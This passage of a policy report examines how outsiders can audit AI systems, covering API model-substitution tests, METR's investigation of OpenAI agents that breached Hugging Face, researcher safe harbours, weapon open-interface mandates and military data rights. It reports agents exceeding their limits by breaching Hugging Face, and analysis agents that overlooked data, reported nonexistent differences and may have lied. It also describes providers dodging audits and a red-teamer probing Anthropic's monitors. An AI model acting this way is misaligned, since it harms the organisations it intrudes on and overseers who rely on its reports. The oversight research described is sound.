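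Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, either by watermarking them or by quantising them (storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model is cheaper to run). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 endpoints (each a single model offered by one provider) at nine companies selling access to Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version differed from Meta's about as much as an entirely different model would.

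Quantisation or an error in the provider's software could also cause a difference, so a difference does not prove fraud. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, as did those of three competitors.

Providers who want to avoid detection are harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same test detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A provider can also mix answers from the real model with answers from a cheaper one, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't work, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give another model's name.

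*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that divert only some requests to another model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each API answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor adjusts for this shift before counting the answers that remain extremely surprising. When a provider diverted 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 7% of simulated audits. In the settings where both methods were compared, the 2024 test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the diversions. But under ordinary user settings, the new method never detected a 10% diversion to the previous release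 of the same model, as served by that model's own developer.

All these methods need something to compare the API with. *API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. They can still compare a reseller's API with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, and it caught all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 commercial endpoints, with no false alarms. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the software tools they choose for a task, and it told the two model versions apart in all 630 pairs it examined. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from the official one. It also warns that a reseller that passes may still serve something else at other times.

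In the triage case, the laboratory could use such a method to check whether the integrator rents the model it claims to. The integrator would have to let the laboratory's prompts bypass its instructions and filters, which would otherwise change the answers. The comparison would not show whether the developer's official API serves the model that the developer tested before release, because the method uses that API as its reference.

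However, outsiders can detect when a developer's API changes by comparing its current answers with its past ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and recorded the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. In trials on open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At the prices they used, monitoring one endpoint for a year would cost 14 cents.

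Researchers found 37 suspected changes at the API endpoints they monitored, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were equally likely everywhere, there would be about a 6% chance of one happening during a four-week audit and a 58% chance that the audit's results would be out of date after a year. But 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, and the researchers found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. Complaints about unannounced changes may therefore apply less to some closed vendors than to companies that host open models. The sample is limited because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large API marketplace returned the probabilities they needed.

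The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Outsiders can detect a change but must rely on the provider to identify it, which is a reason for customers to ask for contracts that require notice of changes.

Stronger proof of a model's identity requires the provider's help. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip that can certify which program they are running. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to check that a provider ran the promised computation, without revealing the model's weights. If the provider agreed to install either one, the laboratory could check that the model has not changed since an earlier audit.

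### The Hugging Face investigation

Evaluators with much better access still depend on the developer's terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a first-hand account of the investigators' six days at OpenAI after the company's agents breached Hugging Face. The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

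METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation's seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about similar incidents, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. A government deciding whether to keep using a vendor would probably want those answers most. OpenAI had a strong position in setting the scope because the investigation was voluntary. According to Goyal and colleagues, the incident did not trigger a report under California's law on frontier AI, which covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents".

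The evidence improved considerably during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts of agents' work for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board involved. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether their collection included the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which suggests that a low limit can reflect the developer's priorities as much as its capacity.

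According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not query the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the team could only read what the agents had done and could not test what they would do in other circumstances.

Some of the limits had little to do with OpenAI's terms. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They overlooked data and in one case reported differences that did not exist, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The investigators still thought they could not have done the work in the available time without the agents.

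OpenAI could redact the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The company allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest and stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though its people had seen the full material.

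METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models and acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this kind of pressure in general terms.

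The report is unusually open about its limits, and OpenAI was cooperative in many ways. That makes it a poor guide to what happens at other companies, because investigators can't write such a report about a company that turns them away.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers without an invitation have to use ordinary accounts, under the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues point out that some security research requires breaking those terms. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer would notice someone splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and spreading them over several accounts. The researcher has to do the same, and the test wouldn't work if the developer exempted those accounts from its monitoring.

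Automatic safeguards can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks interfered with METR's analysis until OpenAI gave the team a version without them. A researcher working from outside might have had no one to ask for that version.

A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from punishment for good-faith testing if they followed certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create this protection for auditors who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability for harm. They draw on penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their computer systems under agreed rules.

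One objection to protecting researchers is that a criminal could claim to be one. Making protection conditional on good practice helps, but someone has to decide who qualifies. If the developer decides, researchers again depend on its discretion. A law or an independent accreditation body would avoid this, though it would probably take longer to set up than a company's own promise.

A safe harbour would do less for the triage laboratory than for someone testing a public chatbot. It could stop the developer from suing the laboratory or closing its account, but it would not raise a rate limit or add a missing feature to the API. A voluntary promise from the developer would not bind the integrator or the cloud host. It is unclear how much testing the current terms prevent, since researchers who are put off seldom leave a record.

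### Developers' reasons and supervised access

Developers' fear of losing trade secrets has some basis. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used the probabilities returned by APIs to work out the internal dimensions of commercial models and to recover one of their layers. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted a feature that made this possible. The providers had a real security problem to fix, but the change also took some useful information away from auditors.

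This is a stronger argument against giving everyone remote access than against admitting a few people under supervision. At OpenAI's offices, METR's team read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including reasoning that the company considered commercially sensitive. OpenAI protected its secrets by limiting what the team could publish. That arrangement leaves the public less informed, but it shows that a developer can let auditors see confidential material without releasing it to everyone.

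Brundage and colleagues describe other safeguards, including monitored company laptops and the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members can see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Software could also keep each side's secrets from the other. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a system that runs evaluations inside a sealed area of a chip, though only on small models not in commercial use.

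Misuse is a more serious worry for some tests. To learn the worst that a model can do, auditors may need a version that does not refuse harmful requests, and such a version would be dangerous if it leaked. Supervision helps reduce this risk too. OpenAI let METR use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions for part of the analysis.

The Hugging Face case offers less guidance on privacy, because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, not customers' conversations. Auditors who need real conversations could run their analysis on the developer's machines and take away only totals. In the triage case, the documents belong to the agency, so protecting other users' privacy is no reason for the developer to refuse tests on those documents. The agency may still need to protect its own secrets.

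The expense and staff time are harder to get around. The investigation used the $400,000 in computing and took up the time of nine OpenAI researchers during a busy period. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even the most basic audit of the kind they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A developer could host a few such visits a year but not one from every university that asked. That is a good reason to limit the number of auditors, but not to let the developer choose them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay for the work instead of the developer.

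Some people now propose embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of more independent outside auditors. Companies have so far tried similar arrangements for short periods. Besides OpenAI's six days with METR, Anthropic gave METR's David Rein three weeks to attack some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Rein had substantial access to internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

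Evaluators who work inside the company can inspect a model more easily, but they have more trouble keeping their tests secret from its developer. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, which is difficult to guarantee on the company's own machines. Evaluators also need the company's permission to return. METR's team got its most complete evidence on its third visit, after OpenAI had read about the gaps in the first two sets of data. An auditor of a government system would need a right to return, because a developer that disliked the auditor's first draft might not offer a second visit.

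## The record of open-interface mandates for weapon systems

METR's investigators went back to OpenAI's offices because the company invited them. A government that buys a system can instead require the vendor to build something that outsiders can connect to. The United States has tried this with weapons for about 30 years, under the policy now called the modular open systems approach, or MOSA. The Department of Defense's *Modular Open Systems Approach* lists five intended benefits: more competition, easier upgrades, innovation, lower costs and systems that work together. Independent evaluation is not on the list. But an auditor needs some of the same things as a rival supplier, above all a documented interface, so the record gives some idea of how well a government can enforce such a requirement.

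### How the approach works

The US Air Force has a standard for air-launched missiles and bombs, the Weapon Open Systems Architecture (WOSA). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses it as an example in its 2025 review, *Weapon Systems Acquisition*.

Engineers first divide the weapon into modules, such as guidance, propulsion and payload, so that they can replace one without redesigning the rest. They then define the interfaces between the modules. For a guidance unit, this might mean specifying the shape of its connector, the voltage it needs and the format of the messages it sends to the fins. A large system can have thousands of interfaces, and opening all of them would cost too much. GAO advises opening the ones around parts that often fail, are likely to change or have to work with other systems.

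Other companies then need the specifications. Under WOSA, each interface either follows an open standard or has a specification that the government owns. Groups of companies write many open standards and charge for a licence to use them.

Finally, someone has to test whether a module conforms to the standard. The Air Force has tools for checking that a weapon's interfaces will accept components built to it. *Readiness for Open Systems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a tougher test, a "shoot-off" in which competing integrators must quickly add another company's technology. Products that follow the same standard can still fail to work together if their makers chose different options within it. One expert at a CSIS workshop compared this to two programmes that both use metric bolts but turn them in opposite directions.

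### What the law requires

Congress made MOSA compulsory for major programmes in 2016 and extended the requirement to other defence acquisition programmes in January 2021. Under section 4401 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, both groups must use the approach "to the maximum extent practicable", but the requirement covers only those major programmes that received approval to start technology or system development after 1 January 2019.

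Section 4401 does not define "practicable", which leaves programmes wide discretion. The main check is in the current section 4402, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*, and it applies only to major programmes. Before a major programme can start system development, the approving official must find in writing either that it has clearly defined its main interfaces and arranged to get the intellectual property rights it needs, or that a MOSA is not practicable. The section does not require a cost calculation to support the finding or a review by anyone outside the Pentagon.

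Fewer programmes will face this check because Congress considerably raised the spending thresholds for major programmes in December 2025. Previously, a programme counted as major if the Pentagon expected to spend more than $525 million developing the system or $3.065 billion buying it, in 2020 dollars.

In the 2021 act, Congress also listed the interface information that vendors should deliver:

- a machine-readable description of how values pass between components;
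- a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards or to interfaces the Pentagon already holds;
- documentation of what each part of a message means.

If a target-recognition module outputs 0.82, the documentation should make clear whether that number is the module's confidence that it has found a tank or a measure of image sharpness.

The requirement covers only the modules that a programme identifies as relevant in its planning documents. It also depends on regulations and guidance that the Pentagon was supposed to issue by January 2022. The guidance came out in February 2025. GAO reported in January 2025 that officials had begun work on MOSA regulations in 2012 and were still drafting them.

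One part of the 2021 act could help an auditor directly, because it requires the Pentagon to store interface information in repositories and to give access to authorised people outside government. Those people may not share or use the information except as authorised. A university laboratory could in principle qualify, but it might then be able to publish only a module's error rate and not the interface details that another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

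Congress changed the rule on standards in December 2025. The armed forces previously had to make sure that major interfaces used widely supported standards as far as practicable. Now they have to make sure that vendors define these interfaces adequately and supply the documentation a third party needs to integrate its own modules, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Senate's version would have required "non-proprietary" interfaces, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary*, but the provision Congress passed omits that word. A vendor can probably keep an interface of its own design if it documents it well. That may be enough for an auditor, who can build test equipment for an unusual interface as long as it is documented. The wording may change again, since the *HR 8800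 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* has a section on MOSA and rights in technical data.

### GAO's review of 20 programmes

GAO examined nine major programmes and 11 from the "middle tier", a faster route for delivering a prototype or finished system within five years. It chose recent programmes, left out major ones that were highly classified or in litigation, read planning documents and interviewed officials. Fourteen of the 20 programmes, including all six run by the Army, reported using a MOSA to at least some extent. Five of the 14 were major programmes and nine were middle-tier.

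These figures probably make weapons look more open than they are. GAO relied on what programmes reported and did not check whether their designs complied. Officials also had a reason to report using MOSA, because Congress and Pentagon leaders both want it and, as CSIS points out, programmes and vendors benefit from the label whether or not a system is open. The 14 programmes also meant different things by the term. The Army designed its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft so that companies could compete for upgrades and repairs throughout its life, while some other programmes mainly wanted their systems to work with other equipment.

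Two programmes adapting the same Navy missile, one run by the Navy and the other by the Air Force, show how flexible the word "practicable" can be. The Navy's programme decided that a MOSA was not practicable because the programme lacked the money, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's programme at first proposed only to repackage the Navy's design to fit inside the F-35A. Air Force leaders rejected that plan, told the programme to use WOSA and obtained funding for it. Air Force officials expect this to make development slower and more expensive but later changes much cheaper. The two programmes seem to have differed mainly in what their leaders wanted and would fund.

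Other programmes gave various reasons for not using a MOSA. Officials modernising the B-52 bomber's radar had planned to use one but were ordered to use an existing radar to save money. They estimated that opening its design would cost $40 million to $60 million and feared it would delay the radar, which ran ten months late anyway. The Navy's hypersonic missile programme was responding to an urgent request and had inherited a closed design from an earlier prototype. A weather satellite programme saw little benefit because it planned only two satellites, which would be too expensive to upgrade after launch. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellite programmes could have reused the parts.

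None of the 20 programmes could show GAO a formal cost-benefit analysis. Pentagon policy did not explicitly require one, and Pentagon officials knew of no accepted method for conducting one.

Planning documents were also weak among the 14 programmes that said they used a MOSA. Only four had specified the minimum set of major components when they invited companies to bid. The Air Force did so for its E-7A radar aircraft, telling bidders which mission components they had to develop and what each should do. The Navy was legally obliged to specify components for its Constellation-class frigate because it was a major programme, but it gave only general aims, such as being easy to upgrade. Bidders could hardly price an interface that nobody had identified, and the Navy would later have trouble proving that the contractor had failed to deliver it.

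The offices that review these documents told GAO that they had limited capacity to check the MOSA parts and left that work to subordinates. Air Force officials had asked for money to hire MOSA experts who would help programmes directly, but the Pentagon left the request out of its budget. A clause giving auditors access could easily fail in the same way, since someone has to check the plans for that access before the vendor builds the system.

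GAO made 14 recommendations, including a method for comparing costs and benefits, better checks on planning documents, and coordination between programmes that could share parts. The Pentagon agreed with all of them. By August 2026, GAO had closed three as implemented. The Pentagon and the Navy had issued guidebooks, and the Army had expanded its own to explain what each planning document should contain.

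Eleven recommendations remained open. In June 2026 a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not working on a method for estimating MOSA's costs and did not plan to keep setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would make clear that they expected every programme to use MOSA, and specialists would work out the details. This may work while those leaders care about MOSA, as the Air Force's missile suggests. But officials could still enforce a written rule after those leaders left.

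### Objections to open designs

Most programmes that decided against a MOSA were worried about early costs. Supporters reply that operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. On a system with a lifetime cost of $1 billion, that is $700 million, so an extra $50 million spent on openness would pay for itself by cutting those costs by about 7%. In practice, the saving would need to be somewhat larger because it arrives years after the spending.

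Nobody has good evidence on whether savings of that size are typical. Pentagon cost analysts pointed GAO to a patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems where open designs had saved money. The Army had a consultant's study that generally supported savings, but nobody had validated it, and the Air Force relied on an analysis from a graduate programme. The programmes that rejected MOSA as too expensive had not done the calculations either. The evidence on retrofitting is clearer. In a 2023 Pentagon survey, programmes reported that adding a MOSA to an existing system was expensive because they had to change the design and buy rights to the interface data. A government that wants auditors to be able to connect to an AI system should therefore ask for an open interface before it signs the contract.

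Integration is another burden. A company that builds a whole weapon has to make the parts work together, but when several companies supply the parts, the government may have to settle disputes over whose module is at fault, and it needs engineers who can do so. CSIS suggests providing laboratories where companies can check their modules against the standard. This helps with faults at the interface, but modules that pass their individual tests can still work poorly together.

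Openness may also make a system easier to attack. Programme officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces could help adversaries find weaknesses, and GAO responded that programmes need to plan for this. Programmes can also restrict who sees a specification, because an interface can be open to approved suppliers without its specification being published online. The 2024 law that requires the Pentagon to publish its MOSA standards allows exceptions for particular contracts. For an auditor's connection, a programme could go further and allow test equipment only on a copy of the system in a laboratory. The results would then depend on how closely the copy matched the system in use.

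Companies may have less reason to invest if they have to share their interfaces. CSIS explains that defence firms often make their profits late, while maintaining a system that nobody else can service. A company that loses that income may raise its initial price or decide not to bid. Industry groups also complained that the Pentagon's draft regulations would require more data rights than the government needed, and the dispute extends to data for repairing equipment. Supporters answer that a company with a good component could sell it to many programmes instead of one. There is some sign of this with WOSA, an Air Force standard, since companies have started offering WOSA-based designs to the Navy.

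CSIS sees the adoption of open standards as a coordination problem. A standard is valuable to a company only if many customers use it, and customers hesitate to adopt one that few companies support. The government can solve this by buying only products that meet the standard. But it then has to turn down cheaper or faster offers that almost meet it, which is hard for an official with a deadline.

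### What an open interface gives an AI auditor

A drone might have a recognition module that identifies targets. The module receives images from a camera module and sends the type and position of each object to the drone's control software. If both interfaces are open, a laboratory with a copy of the recognition module could connect a computer in place of the camera, feed in thousands of images and record the outputs. It could also record the messages between modules during a real flight, then replay the images after an update to check whether the outputs had changed.

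This would solve several problems that evaluators have with commercial models. The laboratory would not face a vendor's rate limit or a mid-test update. The module also could not easily distinguish a test from ordinary use, because the computer would send messages in the same format as the camera. The vendor could still design it to respond differently to images that look artificial, so real recordings would make a better test.

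However, the laboratory would have only black-box access, because the interface documents don't cover the model's weights or training data. If the module mistook ambulances for military trucks, the laboratory could measure how often this happened and under what conditions, but it might not be able to find the cause. It would get grey-box access only if the specification included a confidence score in the output. Adding one is easy while engineers are designing the interface but may be expensive afterwards.

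How engineers divide a system into modules also affects what an auditor can test. If the camera and the recognition model form a single module, its only open interface may be on the output side. The laboratory would then have to show the camera real scenes or pictures on a screen, which is slower and less precise than sending images directly to the model. Similarly, had the agency required an open interface between the triage assistant's rented model and the integrator's filters, the laboratory could compare the model's ranking with the final one and see which component lowered translated reports in the ranking. The law leaves these choices to each programme, and programmes make them with future suppliers in mind.

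A conformance test doesn't catch such faults. It can confirm that the module sends a valid object type in the right field, but "military truck" is a valid type even when the object is an ambulance. Officials should not treat a passed MOSA test as evidence that a module's answers are accurate.

### Which AI purchases the mandate covers

The Pentagon buys systems through six acquisition pathways, each with its own rules. The table shows how its policies for the three most relevant pathways treated MOSA when GAO reported in January 2025.

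| Pathway | Meant for | Policy on MOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Large, complex systems | Managers must use it where feasible and cost-effective |
| Middle tier | Prototypes or finished systems within five years | No specific policy, though the 2021 law applies |
| Software | Software that developers update often | Programmes must use it |

The law covers an AI module inside a new weapon whichever pathway the programme takes. The programme can still argue that openness is not practicable, or leave the module's connection to the rest of the weapon off its list of relevant interfaces.

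The software pathway matters more for a system like the triage assistant. Department of Defense (2026) guidance requires a programme on this pathway to show a working capability within a year of its first funding and update it at least annually. The guidance also lists MOSA among the practices programmes should adopt. According to JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*, a memorandum of 6 March 2025 made the pathway compulsory for software development. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* states that the pathway covers software for both business and weapon systems. If the agency were part of the Pentagon and paid an integrator to develop the assistant, the project would therefore probably have to use a MOSA.

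This obligation is weaker than it looks because it rests largely on the kind of policy that the Pentagon now plans to move away from. The law's general requirement for "other" programmes would remain, but the detailed rules on delivering interface information apply to weapon systems. The 2021 act allows but does not require the Pentagon to extend those rules to other software, including business and cybersecurity systems. The March 2025 memorandum also steers programmes towards contracts called other transactions, which are exempt from most procurement regulations, so officials may have to negotiate interface terms that a standard clause would otherwise supply.

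If the agency instead subscribed to a finished assistant as a commercial cloud service, the mandate would probably have no practical effect. An office that only pays for a subscription may well not be running a "defense acquisition program". Even if it is, the rules on interface delivery do not fit a service that runs on the vendor's computers and serves many customers.

Congress encouraged this kind of purchase in its defence act of December 2025. According to Briefing Papers, agencies must now establish that no suitable commercial product or service exists before buying a non-commercial one, and the Pentagon has explicit authority to buy services priced by use. The act also limits the defence clauses that the Pentagon can impose on commercial subcontractors, mostly to those on a list in its procurement regulations. The list must include clauses under certain laws, but the MOSA law is not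 one of them. The Pentagon could still add a MOSA clause, but it might not reach the developer of the triage assistant's model, because the limits are stricter for supply agreements that serve several contracts at once. An integrator's ordinary API account could well be such an agreement.

Extending the mandate to cloud services might not help auditors much. Developers already publish documentation for their commercial APIs because customers need it to write software, so the laboratory can look up how to format a request to the rented model. It would still need permission to test the agency's own version of the assistant, enough queries to get a precise answer, and notice when the model changes. The agency would have to secure these terms in its contracts with vendors.

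## Disputes over the military's right to repair its equipment

The American armed forces have long signed contracts that left out something they later needed. They own vehicles and aircraft that their mechanics cannot fully repair because the manufacturer controls the manuals, software or designs. Supporters of a "right to repair" want Congress to change this. The dispute is about technical data rights, which are the government's rights to use and share such technical information.

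### Who paid for the design

The government's rights to the technical data for an item it buys depend mainly on who paid to develop the item. If the government paid for all of the development, it can use and share the data however it needs, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces*. If the seller paid for everything, it can usually stop the government from giving the data to outsiders. If both paid, the government normally gets government purpose rights, the licence at the centre of the current dispute.

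| Who paid for development | Usual licence | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Use the data and share it with anyone |
| Both | Government purpose rights | Use it internally and share it with outsiders for government work, such as competing to make spare parts |
| The company alone (technical data) | Limited rights | Use it internally, with few exceptions for sharing |
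| The company alone (software) | Restricted rights | Run it on a limited number of computers, with few exceptions for sharing |

The two sides can also negotiate a special licence.

Under section 3771 of Title 10, a contractor cannot restrict data that is "necessary for operation, maintenance, installation, or training", even if it paid for all the development. Nor can it restrict data on an item's form, fit or function, such as its size and connections. It can, however, restrict detailed manufacturing or process data, which describes how to make the item. The radio company therefore can't stop the Army from sharing instructions for replacing a circuit board, though it can restrict instructions for making one.

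A right to use data has little value if the government never receives the data. The Army could have unlimited rights in the radio's repair manual and still have no copy, if the contract did not require the company to deliver one.

The Pentagon recently rewrote the regulation that applies these rules to contracts. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new text took effect on 1 February 2026 through class deviations, which tell officials to depart from the published regulation. The Pentagon will finalise the text after public comment. Until then, the published version may contain wording that officials no longer use.

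The published *Subpart 227.71* covers technical data for commercial and non-commercial products. In the Department of Defense's new version, *DoD RFO Deviation Part 27*, the subpart covers both technical data and software, but only for non-commercial purchases. The webinar *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready* describes the changes as restructuring, consolidation and plainer language. The new text still implements section 3771, so the rules on funding and maintenance data remain in force, but whether a purchase counts as commercial now matters more.

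### What this means for a bought AI model

When the Pentagon buys a commercial product, the published regulation limits it to acquiring the technical data that the vendor customarily provides to the public, with exceptions for form, fit and function data and for data needed for repair or maintenance. A commercial truck should therefore come with enough information to fix it.

When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it has long accepted the licence that the vendor offers its other customers, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. Vendors do not have to supply technical information that they do not normally give the public, except about changes the government paid for. Officials can negotiate for more, but they start from the vendor's terms. Those terms can restrict both how a customer uses the software and what it publishes. Some database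 vendors, for example, have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without permission.

If the agency with the triage assistant were part of the Pentagon, it would probably have different rights to different components. The developer's commercial terms would govern the rented language model. If the agency paid the integrator to write the filters and instructions, it would normally have broad rights to them and could show them to the university laboratory, provided the contract required the integrator to deliver them. The laboratory could then look for a filter that ranks translated reports lower, but it could not inspect the model behind the filter.

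Fine-tuning makes it harder to work out who paid for what. If the agency paid the integrator to fine-tune a model that the developer had built with its own money, the training might slightly change billions of weights, and nobody could separate the publicly funded work from the privately funded work. Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small additional file, which would be much easier to license separately. An agency that wants rights in the result should therefore negotiate the training method and the licence together.

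The special rule for maintenance data would not help auditors much even if it covered commercial models. Instructions for connecting to a model resemble form, fit and function data, and a user guide resembles a maintenance manual. The training data and code are closer to manufacturing data, because they describe how the developer made the model. Auditors who want to trace a fault to its source need the training data and code most, but the law lets contractors restrict manufacturing data.

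### Repair bills and waiting times

General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking officer in the Marine Corps, gave some of the most specific figures on repair restrictions when he answered written questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren in June 2026. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) included several of his examples in July.

A control panel in the driver's compartment of the Amphibious Combat Vehicle costs $3,040.88 to replace, and a repair through the current exchange contract takes about eight months. Gering wrote that a trained Marine could do the repair in about four hours and that the whole process could take less than a month, but only "with access to an original part". The Marines therefore need parts as well as permission and instructions, and better data rights would not necessarily provide the parts.

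Gering's other example is a mast for a satellite communications antenna. The manufacturer's replacement can cost up to $5,644.37 and take more than seven months to arrive. Marines developed their own version, which they can build in ten hours for $10. The $10 presumably covers only materials, not the Marines' time or the cost of designing and testing the mast. Even if those costs added several hundred dollars a mast, the saving would be large. But building a new mast is manufacturing, so the existing right to maintenance data would probably not have given the Marines the manufacturer's design.

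The F-35 fighter shows the problem on a much larger scale. According to Tusikov's *The Right to Repair Is Vital to National Security and Sovereignty*, GAO criticised the military in 2023 for relying heavily on contractors to maintain the aircraft, whose repairs took 141 days on average. GAO found that military repairers often lacked training and hands-on experience. Tusikov largely blames Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, and other contractors for providing inadequate training materials, limiting which repairs military technicians can do and restricting technical data. The average doesn't show how many of the 141 days were due to missing data, since a technician with a complete manual would still need practice and spare parts.

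The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to list the critical F-35 technical data rights and estimate the cost of buying them for repairs, according to Defense Daily. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the aircraft in 2001. The committee's request, 25 years later, suggests that Congress still lacks a clear account of which rights the government failed to buy.

Goodlede's *'Right to repair' bill could free contractors' grip on military* (2026), which summarises a report by NJ Spotlight News, refers to contractors charging $47,000 for $15 repairs. A gap like that can arise when a small part breaks and the contractor will only replace the whole assembly. The summary does not identify the equipment, so the figure is little evidence of how common such charges are.

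These cases show that some repairs are far slower and more expensive than they need to be, but not how much the armed forces would save overall. Gering was answering questions from a senator who sponsors a right-to-repair provision, and he would naturally choose examples that made the problem clear.

### The bills in Congress

In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Army to seek right-to-repair terms in its existing contracts and to include them in new ones. Changing a signed contract would still require the contractor's agreement, and a contractor with no competitors could charge a high price for it.

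Legislation could go further by changing the terms for every company that sells to the Pentagon. Congress considered a right-to-repair provision for the 2026 defence bill, and the White House supported the idea in broad terms. But contractors got it removed during the final negotiations in late 2025, Roll Call reported. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* explains that the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final text without a formal conference committee. This may have helped the contractors because they had only a few people to persuade.

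The 2026 act did include a milder measure, Section 805, which requires the Pentagon to identify the technical data it lacks and negotiate with contractors to get it. Companies can support this because they keep the right to refuse or to set a price.

Supporters tried a different approach in June 2026, when the House Armed Services Committee adopted a right-to-repair amendment to the 2027 defence policy bill from Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) called it one of the most consequential moments of the session for the defence industry. The committee then approved the bill by 44 votes to 12, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

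The amendment reverses the burden of proof. Under the text that Goodlander (2026), in *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, proposed, the Pentagon would get government purpose rights in all technical data, software and software documentation delivered under its contracts. A contractor could keep tighter control only by proving its entitlement with "clear and convincing evidence". It would have to:

- list each item it wanted to restrict;
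- document that private money had paid for the development;
- separate out anything in which the government already had unlimited rights;
- mark the restricted portions of what it delivered.

A contractor that failed to do any of this would lose the restriction. For important spare parts that are not commercial items, an incorrect marking could have the same effect. The amendment would also let the Pentagon share detailed manufacturing data to support wartime or contingency operations if the original supplier could not meet the need. It would apply only to future solicitations and awards, so the Marines would get no new rights under their existing contracts.

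The amendment is ambiguous about which data its new reference to government purpose rights covers. It inserts the reference into the existing rule on maintenance data, just after the words that exclude manufacturing data, so the reference could apply to either kind. If it applied to maintenance data, it might even weaken the government's position, because the government already gets unlimited rights in much of that data.

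The Senate committee adopted a similar provision, which Warren sponsored with the Republican Tim Sheehy. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes it as narrower than the House version. The Senate provision covers contracts to acquire "noncommercial products", according to the text quoted by Defense Daily. The House version would also cover commercial products and services.

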